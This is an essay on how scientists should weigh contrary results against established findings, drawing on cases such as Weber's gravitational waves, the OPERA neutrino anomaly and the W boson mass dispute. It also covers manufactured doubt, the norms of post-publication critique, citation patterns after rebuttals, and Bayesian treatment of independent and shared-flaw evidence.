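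A reproducible contrary result still doesn't settle what is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, illustrates Duhem's argument with Newton's theory of gravity. The theory alone doesn't predict where a planet will appear in the sky. To predict that, an astronomer must add assumptions about the planet's mass, the other bodies in the solar system and the way the atmosphere bends light. If the theory and these assumptions together imply that the planet will appear in a certain place, and it doesn't, the astronomer can deduce only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions, such as the one about the atmosphere, is false.

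Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century, when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths. In 1846 they found that an unknown planet, which they named Neptune, was pulling Uranus off course. They suspected another unknown planet was affecting Mercury, but nobody could find one. Mercury's motion stayed unexplained until 1915, when Einstein accounted for it with a new theory of gravity.

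The strict form would have required everyone to distrust Newton's theory for more than fifty years. The contrary result was correct and the theory was false, so in one sense the rule would have been right. But astronomers were also right to keep using the theory for almost everything else, and they could not have known in advance that Mercury would turn out differently from Uranus.

Despite Duhem's problem, scientists aren't free to blame whatever they like for a contrary result. Worrall gives two grounds for blaming the theory. The first is that there are independent reasons to think the other assumptions are more likely to be true than the theory is. The second is that a rival theory fits the observation without special adjustments and then correctly predicts something else, while the old theory fits only after someone adjusts its assumptions to make it fit.

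A contrary study also depends on assumptions about its instruments, sample and analysis. When two studies conflict, we can't tell by logic alone which one relies on a false assumption.

### Weber's gravitational waves

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that in some disputes experiments can't settle the question either. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Weber had hung large aluminium bars in Maryland and near Chicago and looked for moments when both vibrated at once. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing, and by the mid-1970s few physicists believed him.

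In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that the failed replications couldn't have settled the matter alone. Physicists can tell whether a detector is good only by knowing whether it gives the right answer, but they need a good detector to learn the right answer, which here means whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth. Collins called this circle the *experimenter's regress*. Weber could say that his critics had built poor detectors, and the critics could say that he had detected noise. Collins concluded that physicists broke the circle partly through social factors such as reputation and the forcefulness of one leading critic.

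If Collins is right, the rebuttal requirement would be very hard to defend, because whether anyone has answered a contrary result would depend on who is persuasive.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the critics had good reasons, documented in the published record. They had calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy and could show that the detectors picked them up. Weber's method of analysis did worse on such pulses. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still found no signal. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced spurious coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences with another group's detector, but a mix-up over time zones meant that the two sets of data had been recorded about four hours apart.

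Collins replied that calibration assumes the test pulses resemble real gravitational waves, which was part of what the two sides disputed. That is a fair point about calibration, but it doesn't address the coincidences four hours apart. A physicist didn't need to know anything about gravitational waves to see that the method could find coincidences where there were none. These were undercutting defeaters, and with them physicists could break the circle without first agreeing on the right answer.

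They left open whether gravitational waves exist. In 2015 the LIGO observatories detected some, far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

### A loose cable

In two more recent cases in physics, a precise measurement contradicted well-established theory. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a particle detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, seemed to travel faster than light, covering the 730 kilometres about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would. The gap was about six times its standard error, so chance was not a plausible explanation.

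Physicists already had evidence that could outweigh this result. In 1987, light and neutrinos from an exploding star reached the Earth within hours of each other, after travelling for about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA measured, the neutrinos would have arrived about four years before the light. A defender of OPERA could reply that the star's neutrinos had much less energy, so their speed was a separate question. But most physicists assumed that OPERA had made a mistake, although nobody could yet say what it was.

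Some suspected that the pulses from CERN were too long to time accurately. The team repeated the measurement in the autumn with much shorter pulses and again found that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. This answered the objection about pulse length, but both runs used the same timing equipment. Early in 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal to the detector's clock had not been fully screwed in. The fault delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem early, while a smaller clock error made them seem late. After the team corrected both errors, the measured speed of the neutrinos was consistent with that of light, as was the speed measured by ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory.

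The faulty cable is about as good an answer as a contrary result can get. The team could measure the fault, it was the right size and in the right direction to explain the anomaly, and the anomaly disappeared once they corrected it. Still, physicists who doubted OPERA in 2011 weren't unreasonable for doing so without knowing about the cable.

### The W boson, with no cable so far

In 2022 the CDF collaboration published the most precise measurement yet of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries one of the fundamental forces. The data came from the Tevatron, a Fermilab collider that had closed years before. CDF's value was 80,433.5 ± 9.4 megaelectronvolts (MeV), while the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of particles and forces, implies about 80,353 ± 6 MeV. The difference is only 0.1%, but it is about seven times its standard error. Strassler (2024) explained in *The W Boson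 Falls Back In Line* that either the Standard Model is missing something or the CDF measurement is wrong.

CDF disagrees with other experiments as well. Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, combined all available results and found only a 0.5% probability of compatibility. They then removed each measurement in turn. Without CDF, the probability rose to 91% and the average mass was 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV.

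The CMS collaboration at CERN announced its own measurement in September 2024, and Moskowitz reported in *Scientific American* that it appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) gives the mass as 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV. This agrees with the Standard Model and is 73.3 MeV below CDF's value, or about 5.4 standard errors if the two experiments' errors are independent.

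There are good reasons to trust the CMS result. The team analysed 117 million events and hid the answer by adding a random offset of up to 500 MeV in either direction. It removed the offset only after fixing its procedures, so that nobody could steer towards the expected value. It also tested the method on the Z boson, whose mass physicists know very precisely. A Z can decay into two muons, and a W into one muon and a neutrino that the detector can't see. The team ignored one of the Z's muons, as if it were a neutrino, and got a mass consistent with the known one.

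These are reasons to believe CMS, but none identifies a mistake by CDF. The two teams used different methods. For example, unlike earlier experiments at such colliders, CMS didn't use measurements of Z production to adjust its prediction of how W bosons move. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the 73 MeV gap.

Fermilab nevertheless announced in 2024 that the CMS result had solved the mystery. The CMS paper claimed only "a substantial step towards resolving the W boson mass puzzle", which seems closer to the truth. Ashutosh Kotwal of Duke University, who worked on the CDF analysis, told Duke Today (2025) that "we can't both be right" and that one of the techniques could have a hidden flaw. A Greek news report from 2026, *CERN Νέος υπολογισμός της μάζας του μποζονίου W*, quotes him as calling any conclusions premature. He said that CDF had used six methods to extract the mass and that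 CMS had so far published only one of them.

The CMS paper cites an average that excludes CDF as the current experimental value. Leaving out a result because it disagrees with the others is risky, since the rest will then look more consistent than the evidence really is. Averaging everything isn't attractive either. CDF and CMS alone would average about 80,399 MeV, nearly four standard errors from each, and if one team has made a mistake, there is no reason to expect the true value to lie in the middle.

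A later result strengthens the case for excluding CDF. Amoroso and colleagues published the average without CDF before CMS announced its result, which differed from that average by only 9 MeV, well within the uncertainty. A reader should probably believe that the W boson's mass is close to the Standard Model's prediction and that CDF has an error nobody has found. But this is a judgment that other evidence outweighs CDF, and the ± 13.3 MeV on the average doesn't account for the chance that CDF is right.

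## Whose objections deserve an answer, and whether answers are given

CDF's measurement deserves an explanation because it came from an experienced team with good data. Many contrary results come from weaker studies, and some come from people with a financial interest in disagreeing. Nobody has time to answer them all, so anyone who applies the moderate form of the rebuttal requirement must choose which ones to answer.

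According to *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds that authors have an obligation to respond to substantive criticisms of their articles. Editors have a lot of freedom in how they apply the committee's rules.

The American philosopher Helen Longino gave the best-known argument for a duty to answer objections. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption rarely notice it. One of her examples is early humans' chipped stones. Anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while those who assumed that women's gathering drove it took them for tools to dig up and prepare plants. Neither group could have discovered its assumption by looking harder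 at the stones, but a critic who didn't share it could point it out.

Longino therefore treated objectivity as something that a community achieves through criticism. She set out four norms for such a community:

- Venues: there are recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Uptake: people respond to criticism, and their views change over time because of it.
- Shared standards: critics and defenders appeal to some of the same standards, so that a criticism is relevant to the people it addresses.
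- Tempered equality: arguments count for their merits, whatever the power of the person making them. "Tempered" allows for differences in knowledge.

Uptake of criticism gives the most support to a rebuttal requirement. Surviving years of criticism makes a finding more trustworthy only if the criticism could have changed somebody's mind. If researchers ignore their critics, a finding will survive whether or not it is true.

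But this argument doesn't support the strict form. Longino gave the duty to the community as a whole, and a community can take a criticism seriously without being able to rebut it. Critics have the same duty, so they must respond to what others say about their objections.

### Doubt as a product

Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* quotes Longino as saying that dissenting voices "must be cultivated". For about fifty years from the mid-1950s, tobacco companies cultivated dissent for their own reasons, funding research and advocacy that denied that smoking causes lung cancer or that second-hand smoke does harm. An internal industry memo included the line "doubt is our product". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway later found many of the same strategies in the disputes over acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change.

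A company can do this without faking any data. Suppose its product is harmful, and it pays for 40 studies so small that each has only a 20% chance of detecting the harm. About 32 of them will find no significant effect, and the company can publish those and withhold the other eight. As studies A and B showed, a non-significant result often doesn't conflict with other findings, but a legislator who hears about 32 studies that found no harm may not know that.

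If each of the 32 counts as a contrary result, the strict form requires researchers to answer all of them before anyone may trust the finding of harm. The company can then pay for more contrary results. Even if every answer succeeds, writing them takes time that researchers could have spent on new work, and the company may only want delay.

### Tests for dissent that nobody has to answer

Longino's norms of uptake and shared standards suggest a limit on the duty to answer objections. If these norms apply to everyone, critics who ignore replies to their objections, or who reject the field's standards, may lose their claim to an answer.

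Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), doubts that the uptake test can deal with manufactured doubt. Somebody has to judge whether critics are ignoring the replies or still have genuine concerns, and a tobacco researcher could always claim to be unconvinced. Requiring shared standards raises a similar problem, because nearly every dissenter accepts some standards, such as agreement with observation, while a longer list would exclude people who object to the standards themselves.

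The uptake test works better when readers apply it to objections instead of people, because anyone can check whether a new paper repeats an old objection without mentioning the published reply, while nobody can see whether a critic is sincere. Researchers would then owe one answer to each objection, however many people repeat it. A company could still invent new objections, but doubt would be harder to produce.

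Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a different test in 2015. It relies on *inductive risk*, which is the risk that comes with accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. As Elliott explains, they held that dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
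2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenting research avoids risks to producers, such as the loss of sales from a needless ban, at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The producers' risks and the public's risks fall largely on different people.

The dissent about tobacco meets all four conditions. It relied on dubious standards and protected the companies' profits, while smokers and the people around them bore most of the harm.

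The main critics of such tests are the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in their book *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, are working against the financial interests of drug companies. Both are clear cases of harmful dissent, yet they fail the third condition. Miller notes that this doesn't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, but a test that misses two such prominent cases isn't very useful.

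De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object to the condition about standards, because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has violated them. They differ, for example, over what is signal and what is noise.

Miller's own proposal has three conditions, and any one of them is enough to make dissent inappropriate:

- The dissent came from a politically illegitimate process, or became a basis for public action through one. Massive lobbying would be an example.
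- Accepting the dissent would distribute the risks of error unfairly.
- The dissenters use thresholds of evidence outside a workable range, or choose them so that some results are unlikely to appear.

The last condition is the most useful for deciding what to believe. Miller illustrates it with an industry researcher who in 2001 fed ladybugs corn genetically modified to contain an insect-killing toxin. After eight days, almost all of them were dead. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. Even without knowing the researcher's motives, a reader can see that the second experiment could hardly have found the harm.

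Miller allows thresholds to vary within the workable range. Under the usual 5% significance level, researchers treat a substance as safe until someone shows otherwise, and he thinks a community might reasonably use 7% when the danger is serious. A threshold of 45% would be useless because researchers would accept results only slightly better than chance.

The conditions about legitimacy and fairness are harder to defend as guides to belief, because a company can lobby for a true claim. Miller replies that scientific claims depend partly on the value judgments researchers make during their research, so flawed judgments lead to flawed claims. This is plausible when the judgment affects how much evidence researchers demand. It's much less plausible for lobbying that begins after the research is finished, because that lobbying changes what governments do with a result but not whether it is true.

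Sometimes the two sides also disagree about who bears the risk. Some people who deny that HIV causes AIDS believe the treatment causes the symptoms, so they see treating patients as the unfair risk, while doctors see withholding treatment that way. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, made the deniers' view a basis for public health policy.

In such cases Miller would side with whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms, rely on evidence from a variety of methods, and are socially diverse. A policymaker can check some of this without being an expert, which is an advantage. But checking whether varied evidence supports a view is already a way of weighing the whole body of evidence. Someone who has done it has a good idea of how much weight the dissent deserves, and may not need a separate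 test for whether to ignore it.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object that even a perfect test for bad dissent would leave people to decide whether to ban it, challenge it or discredit the dissenters, and none of these looks promising to them. They would rather address the distrust of scientific institutions that makes bad dissent persuasive. Elliott replies that building trust takes a long time, while journalists and policymakers have to decide what to do with dissent now. He thinks tests like Miller's can identify egregious cases but will leave many others unclear. One unclear case is bisphenol A, a chemical suspected of disrupting hormones. Some commentators attribute doubts about its harm at ordinary doses to the chemical industry's influence, while others think the doubts deserve a hearing.

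Another option is to give a dubious study little weight without declaring that it deserves no answer. In 2003 the *BMJ* published a study that found no clear link between second-hand smoke and deaths from smoking-related disease. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, one of its authors complains that the study drew more than 150 mostly negative responses on the journal's website, and that none of the critics he discusses had contacted the authors first. He also quotes the epidemiologist Jonathan Samet, who told the *Los Angeles Times* that the study was very flawed and went against so much evidence that it "just doesn't contribute".

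If Samet was right about the flaws, they are a good reason to give the study little weight. The other evidence is a good reason to think its result is wrong, but, as with CDF's measurement, it isn't a reason to leave the study out.

### What happens to a critical letter

Philosophers have mostly discussed when researchers may refuse to answer. In practice many authors don't answer at all, even when the criticism is serious.

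The *BMJ*'s website lets readers post responses to any article, which makes it a good place to check whether authors answer their critics. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 350 research papers from 2005 to 2007 and found that 105 had drawn a substantive criticism, meaning one that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. The authors replied in only 47 of those cases. The journal's editorial on the study, *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, described criticism after publication as "the final arbiter" of what a paper means.

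Two editors also rated how severe each criticism was, and the average rating was the same whether or not the authors had replied. In that sample, then, the presence or absence of a reply did not indicate whether a criticism was trivial or unanswerable. A missing reply may reflect the authors' habits more than the quality of the finding.

When authors replied, the critics rated the replies much lower than the editors did. Neither group rated replies to severe criticisms higher than replies to mild ones. A rule that demands an answer therefore also needs someone to decide whether a reply answers the criticism, and the critic and the authors are both poor choices.

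Many journals offer no way to submit a critique of an article they have published. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the policies of 330 journals, the top 15 in each of 22 disciplines, and found that only 207 accepted such critiques. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, but only two of the 15 in mathematics. Of the 123 journals that did not accept them, 83 belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines require journals to allow debate after publication.

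Journals that accept critiques often limit them severely. *The Lancet* allowed letters of 250 words within two weeks of publication, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words within three weeks. The statistician Douglas Altman, who had complained about such deadlines for years, recalled in *Unjustified Restrictions on Letters to the Editor* (2005) that he had described them as a "statute of limitations" that protects authors after a short period. Word limits have some justification, since most criticisms can be brief, but a two-week deadline is much harder to justify because it rules out any criticism that depends on reanalysing the data.

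Hardwicke and colleagues then took a random sample of 2,066 articles that these journals had published in 2018. Only 39 of them, or 1.9%, linked to a critique. Those 39 articles had 58 critiques, 51 of which contained no new data or analysis. The original authors replied to 44 of the critiques and said in 41 of their replies that their conclusions were unchanged. Only two critiques led to a correction.

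Many of the critiques may have been mistaken, or too minor to affect the conclusions, and the study didn't judge whether the replies were justified, so these numbers don't establish that authors are stubborn. Still, few exchanges could have changed anyone's mind. Only two of the 44 replies included new data and four included new analyses, so both sides were mostly arguing about existing evidence.

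*COMPare* (2019) checked the quality of replies. The team wrote to five leading medical journals about 58 trials that had misreported their outcomes, meaning the published results didn't match what the researchers had said in advance they would measure. This error is simple to verify. The researchers who replied did so at length, but many of their statements were inaccurate, and some replies attacked the critics personally. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the initial letters, so the researchers behind those trials never had to reply.

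### Citations after a rebuttal

A published objection can't affect later research unless somebody reads it. Several teams have tried to measure this by counting citations.

Banobi, Branch and Hilborn (2011) followed seven prominent fisheries papers from *Science* and *Nature*, along with 24 published rebuttals of them. They wrote that they "offer only discouragement" to people who believe science corrects itself. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that the originals had collected 2,982 citations and the rebuttals 323. The average original drew 17 times as many citations a year as the average rebuttal. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, only about 5% of the citations of the originals were critical, and citations didn't fall after the rebuttals appeared. Some papers cited a rebuttal as if it supported the original.

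The sample is small, and two of the three researchers, Branch and Hilborn, had a stake in the result because both had written rebuttals of one of the seven papers. Citation counts are also a crude measure of belief. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen pointed out that researchers in some fields stop citing a discredited paper, and then have no reason to cite the rebuttal either. That could explain why rebuttals get few citations, but not why citations of the originals held up.

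This may be partly because people cite the originals for other claims. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, returned to the most contentious of the seven, a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and colleagues. That paper projected that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048, and critics published ten rebuttals. Branch read 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. About 40% cited it for its main argument, that the loss of marine species reduces what people get from the oceans.

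Worm's co-authors mentioned the projection in only one of their 55 later papers that cited their own work. Single authors mentioned it in 28% of papers, and teams of ten or more in 2%. Branch suspects that people who knew about the controversy avoided the projection, and that a large team is more likely to include someone who knows. If so, the rebuttals had some influence that the earlier citation counts did not measure. But ecologists may also have cited the species argument just because it was closer to their own work.

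Replications make a cleaner test than rebuttals, because some succeed and others fail. Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, started with 204 economics studies that someone had later tried to replicate. By the replicators' account, 111 of the replications refuted the original, 41 confirmed it and 52 were mixed. For each original, Coupé and Reed looked for unreplicated studies from the same year and field that had nearly the same number of citations before the replication. They then compared how often the replicated and unreplicated studies were cited afterwards.

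Replicated studies gained between 0.5 and 2 extra citations a year, perhaps because the replication drew attention to them. Coupé and Reed found no citation penalty for studies with negative replications in any of their analyses.

However, their study could easily have missed a small penalty. Close matches are easier to find for obscure papers, and a typical paper in their closely matched samples had fewer than ten citations in total when the replication appeared. If such a paper receives two citations a year, a 10% penalty means one lost citation every five years.

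Two psychology studies seem to disagree about whether a failed replication reduces an article's citations. Von Hippel, in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), followed 98 of the articles that the Open Science Collaboration had tried to replicate. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined 228 papers that had failed to replicate and reported an average decline of 14%, which grew over time.

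Both studies estimate that citations fall after a failed replication, and by fairly similar amounts, though one abstract concludes that failed replications did little to reduce a paper's influence and the other that they may help science to correct itself. The studies also made different comparisons, since the later one looked for a change in each paper's own citation pattern. The simplest reading is that a failed replication reduces a psychology paper's later citations by about a tenth, which is a small drop for a result that didn't hold up.

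Von Hippel also found that fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study cited the replication attempt. This is more worrying than the citation totals, because an author can have good reasons to cite a finding that failed to replicate, but should usually tell readers about the failure. By this measure, almost none of the articles met even the version of the rebuttal requirement that calls only for disclosure.

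The problem may persist even when the replication is famous. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021) looked at four psychology findings that large multi-laboratory projects had contradicted. Other researchers kept citing the original studies at a similar rate, with slightly fewer favourable citations and slightly more unfavourable ones, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The slow path to self-correction in science*.

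Retraction, where a journal withdraws a paper, seems to work much better. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical research in which retraction cut annual citations by 65% and 69%. But a 2026 preprint found almost no effect. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, it followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one Iranian nutrition researcher, whose work four scientists had reported to the journals in 2019. The journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38, put other notices on 41 and left 70 without a notice. Citations rose and fell in much the same way for papers with and without notices.

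Timing probably explains part of the difference. The notices appeared about five years after publication on average, and citations normally peaked after about four to five and a half years, so most of the flagged papers were already near or past their peak. The four scientists, who also wrote the preprint, believe the result applies more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who studies the use of retracted research, was less convinced that one author's work can show this. Her caution seems right, since there were only 23 retractions.

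This record is a problem for both rules. Someone who demands a rebuttal may never learn that there was an objection, and someone who weighs all the evidence may be missing the contrary part of it. Since neither can rely on the papers that cite a finding to mention objections to it, both have to search for contrary results themselves.

### Opponents who agree on a test

The fisheries dispute ended better than its citation record suggests. Branch describes how Worm and Hilborn, who had written three of the rebuttals, met for a radio interview and decided that a public fight helped nobody. They invited about 20 other scientists to compile new data with them. Together they found that 63% of the fisheries they assessed had fewer fish than needed to produce the largest sustainable catch, but that in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems, fishing had fallen to a sustainable rate or below. Each side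 had been partly right, and an exchange of letters would probably not have produced these findings.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree on a test before they have the results, and write down what each side predicts and what each outcome would mean. This should prevent the kind of argument that followed the 2015 psychology replications, when critics blamed the methods after they had seen the results.

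A recent example is a project comparing two leading theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when information about it spreads widely through the brain, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front, playing a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts work together as a whole, and its proponents look for it mainly towards the back of the brain. Each theory had its own supporting evidence, but nobody had tested them directly against each other. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out a plan to do so. Its authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory.

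The results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). A consortium with no commitment to either theory showed clearly visible images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised with each other for as long as the image was visible. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity, called *ignition*, when the image disappeared.

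The consortium didn't find the sustained synchronisation that integrated information theory predicted, and it generally didn't find the ignition that the workspace theory predicted when the image disappeared. The prefrontal cortex also carried less information about some features of the images than the workspace theory implied. But some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image lasted, as integrated information theory predicts, and frontal areas synchronised with early visual areas, which fits the workspace theory.

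The experiment didn't settle the dispute. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on the first results from 2023, said that if integrated information theory did not win, "its contender certainly did worse". *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) describes another round, for which proponents of both theories have since made predictions. Experimenters will record from the brains of monkeys and mice, and stimulate or silence parts of the prefrontal cortex to see what changes.

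Two theories can both be wrong, so a failed prediction by one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Proponents can also blame a failed prediction on the extra assumptions they needed to derive it, which is known as Duhem's problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from an adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains that the format can make this worse. The organisers want experiments for which every theory has a prediction, so proponents of some theories have to stretch them to provide one. The resulting test may concern a side issue on which those proponents had little confidence.

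The 2025 experiment still achieved more than an ordinary exchange of papers, because the proponents had agreed in advance what the outcomes would mean and can't easily dismiss the failures as irrelevant. Neither side won, but a reader should probably have somewhat less confidence in both theories as they stood before the experiment.

INTREPID's organisers don't expect one experiment to decide between their theories. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026), each experiment is most informative about one theory, and the consortium will analyse all the results together by Bayesian model comparison. This method scores each theory by how probable it made the observed results. A failed prediction lowers a theory's score a lot if its proponents were confident in it, and much less if they had said beforehand that they were unsure.

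## Weighing all the evidence by probability

INTREPID's Bayesian model comparison is a formal way to weigh all the evidence together, and the same approach works for ordinary findings. To use it, a reader has to decide which evidence to include and how much each piece should change their mind.

The standard rule for which evidence to include is the *requirement of total evidence*, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950. As Schurz states it, anyone estimating the probability of a hypothesis should take account of all the relevant evidence they have. A reader can't leave out a contrary result because it is inconvenient. They also can't set the favourable results aside until someone has answered the contrary one, which is roughly what the strict form of the rebuttal requirement involves.

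In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good argued for the requirement on practical grounds. According to Graves (1989), Good argued that people can't raise their expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) by ignoring information they already have. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the result as a proof that a coherent person always prefers to collect free evidence. Torsell also finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

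Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment is as likely to help as to do an equal amount of harm. On average, treating the patient is then no better than doing nothing. A free study is available that detects a benefit 80% of the time when the treatment helps and falsely indicates one 5% of the time when it harms. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, there is a 40% chance of helping the patient and only a 2.5% chance of harming them. Using the study is therefore better than ignoring it, even though it might mislead.

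### Three positive results and one null

To work out how far a result should change someone's mind, it helps to use odds. Odds of 4 to 1 on a finding mean that it is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a study with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the finding is true as if it is false. A null result is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, times as probable. If three independent studies are positive and a fourth is null, the combined ratio is 16 × 16 × 16 × 0.21, or about 862. A reader who began at even odds should be 99.9% confident in the finding. A sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against it should be at about 8.6 to 1 in favour, or 90%.

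The null result has lowered the odds by a factor of nearly five, although nobody has explained it. If someone later showed that the null study was worthless, the odds would return to 4,096 to 1, but the first reader's confidence would rise only from 99.88% to 99.98%.

The example of the ten teams showed that an occasional null result is normal when an effect is real. Four studies of a real effect, each with 80% power, are as likely to split three to one in its favour as to all find it (41% each). If the effect isn't real, a three-to-one split in its favour turns up about once in 2,100 sets of four studies.

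A null result from a weak study should count for much less. The company published 32 null results from studies with 20% power and withheld eight positive ones. Each null result lowers the odds of harm by a factor of only about 1.2, but a reader who takes all 32 at face value will reach odds of about 245 to 1 against harm. Each withheld result would multiply the odds of harm by 4, so the odds from all 40 studies are about 268 to 1 in favour of harm.

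### A flaw that the studies share

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the studies are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the finding was true, learning one study's result would not help us predict another's. Studies that use the same questionnaire or laboratory method may not be independent, because a flaw in it can distort all their results.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three positive studies share a flaw, and that the flaw makes each of them positive 80% of the time whether or not the finding is true. The calculation then goes like this:

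1. If the finding is true, each study has an 80% chance of a positive result, with or without the flaw. The probability of three positives is 0.8³, or 0.512.
2. If the finding is false and there is no flaw, the probability of three positives is 0.05³, or 0.000125. There is a 90% chance of no flaw, so this contributes 0.0001125.
3. If the finding is false and there is a flaw, the probability of three positives is 0.512. There is a 10% chance of the flaw, so this contributes 0.0512.
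4. The total probability of three positives if the finding is false is therefore 0.0513, and the likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.0513, or about 10.

| Positive studies | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 256 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 9.98 |
| 30 | About 10³⁶ | 10 |

More studies of the same kind can rule out luck but not the flaw, which would produce the same results as a true finding. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of the flaw, or 10 in this case.

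Adding a null result from a method without the flaw lowers the ratio from 10 to about 2.1, so a reader who began undecided goes from 91% confident to 68%. The same null result made almost no difference when the positive studies were independent. A null result from a study with the same possible flaw would lower the ratio only to 9.9, because a flawed study gives a null result one time in five anyway.

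People who believe the finding could respond by discrediting the null study, which would bring the ratio back up to 10. But if they could show that the supporting studies don't have the flaw, the ratio would rise to 862, even with the null result still unexplained. Answering a contrary result is therefore most valuable when the result points to an error that the supporting studies may share. In this example, the null result raises the probability of the flaw from 18% to 39% for a reader who began undecided, which is a good reason to look for it.

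If nobody can check for the flaw directly, researchers can test the finding with a new method that can't have the flaw. One positive result would raise the ratio from 10 to about 160, which is more than any number of repeats could do.

### Is varied evidence always stronger?

This supports the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence gives a hypothesis stronger support. Some philosophers thought they could prove it, but it has exceptions.

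Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that has a probability *r* of being reliable. A reliable instrument always gives the right reading, while an unreliable one gives random readings, each with a probability *a* of being positive. In this model, two positive readings of the same thing from two different instruments give more support than two from a single instrument only if 1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than zero.

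If *a* and *r* are both 20%, that expression is −0.28, so two positive readings from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments. In the simplest case, where the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, two from one instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 7.25, while one from each of two multiplies them by 5.06. An unreliable instrument that rarely gives a positive reading probably wouldn't give two in a row, so the repetition is a reason to trust the instrument.

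This assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a fresh random answer each time, whereas a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same way every time. François Claveau made this criticism in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) and modelled unreliable sources as consistently biased. In his model, the second reading from the same instrument in the example above would add nothing, so the odds would go up by a factor of only 2.25 and two instruments would be better. However, Claveau found new exceptions among partly independent sources.

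Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found another kind of exception, which doesn't require a poor source. Their numbers would fit a disease that causes each of two signs in 33% of patients, while only 1% of healthy people have either sign. A doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, and uses a laboratory that is 75% likely to be reliable. If the laboratory reports one sign, the probability of disease rises to 79%. If it then reports the other sign, the probability falls to 67%. Only about one in nine patients with the disease would have both signs, but a laboratory biased towards positive results would always report both.

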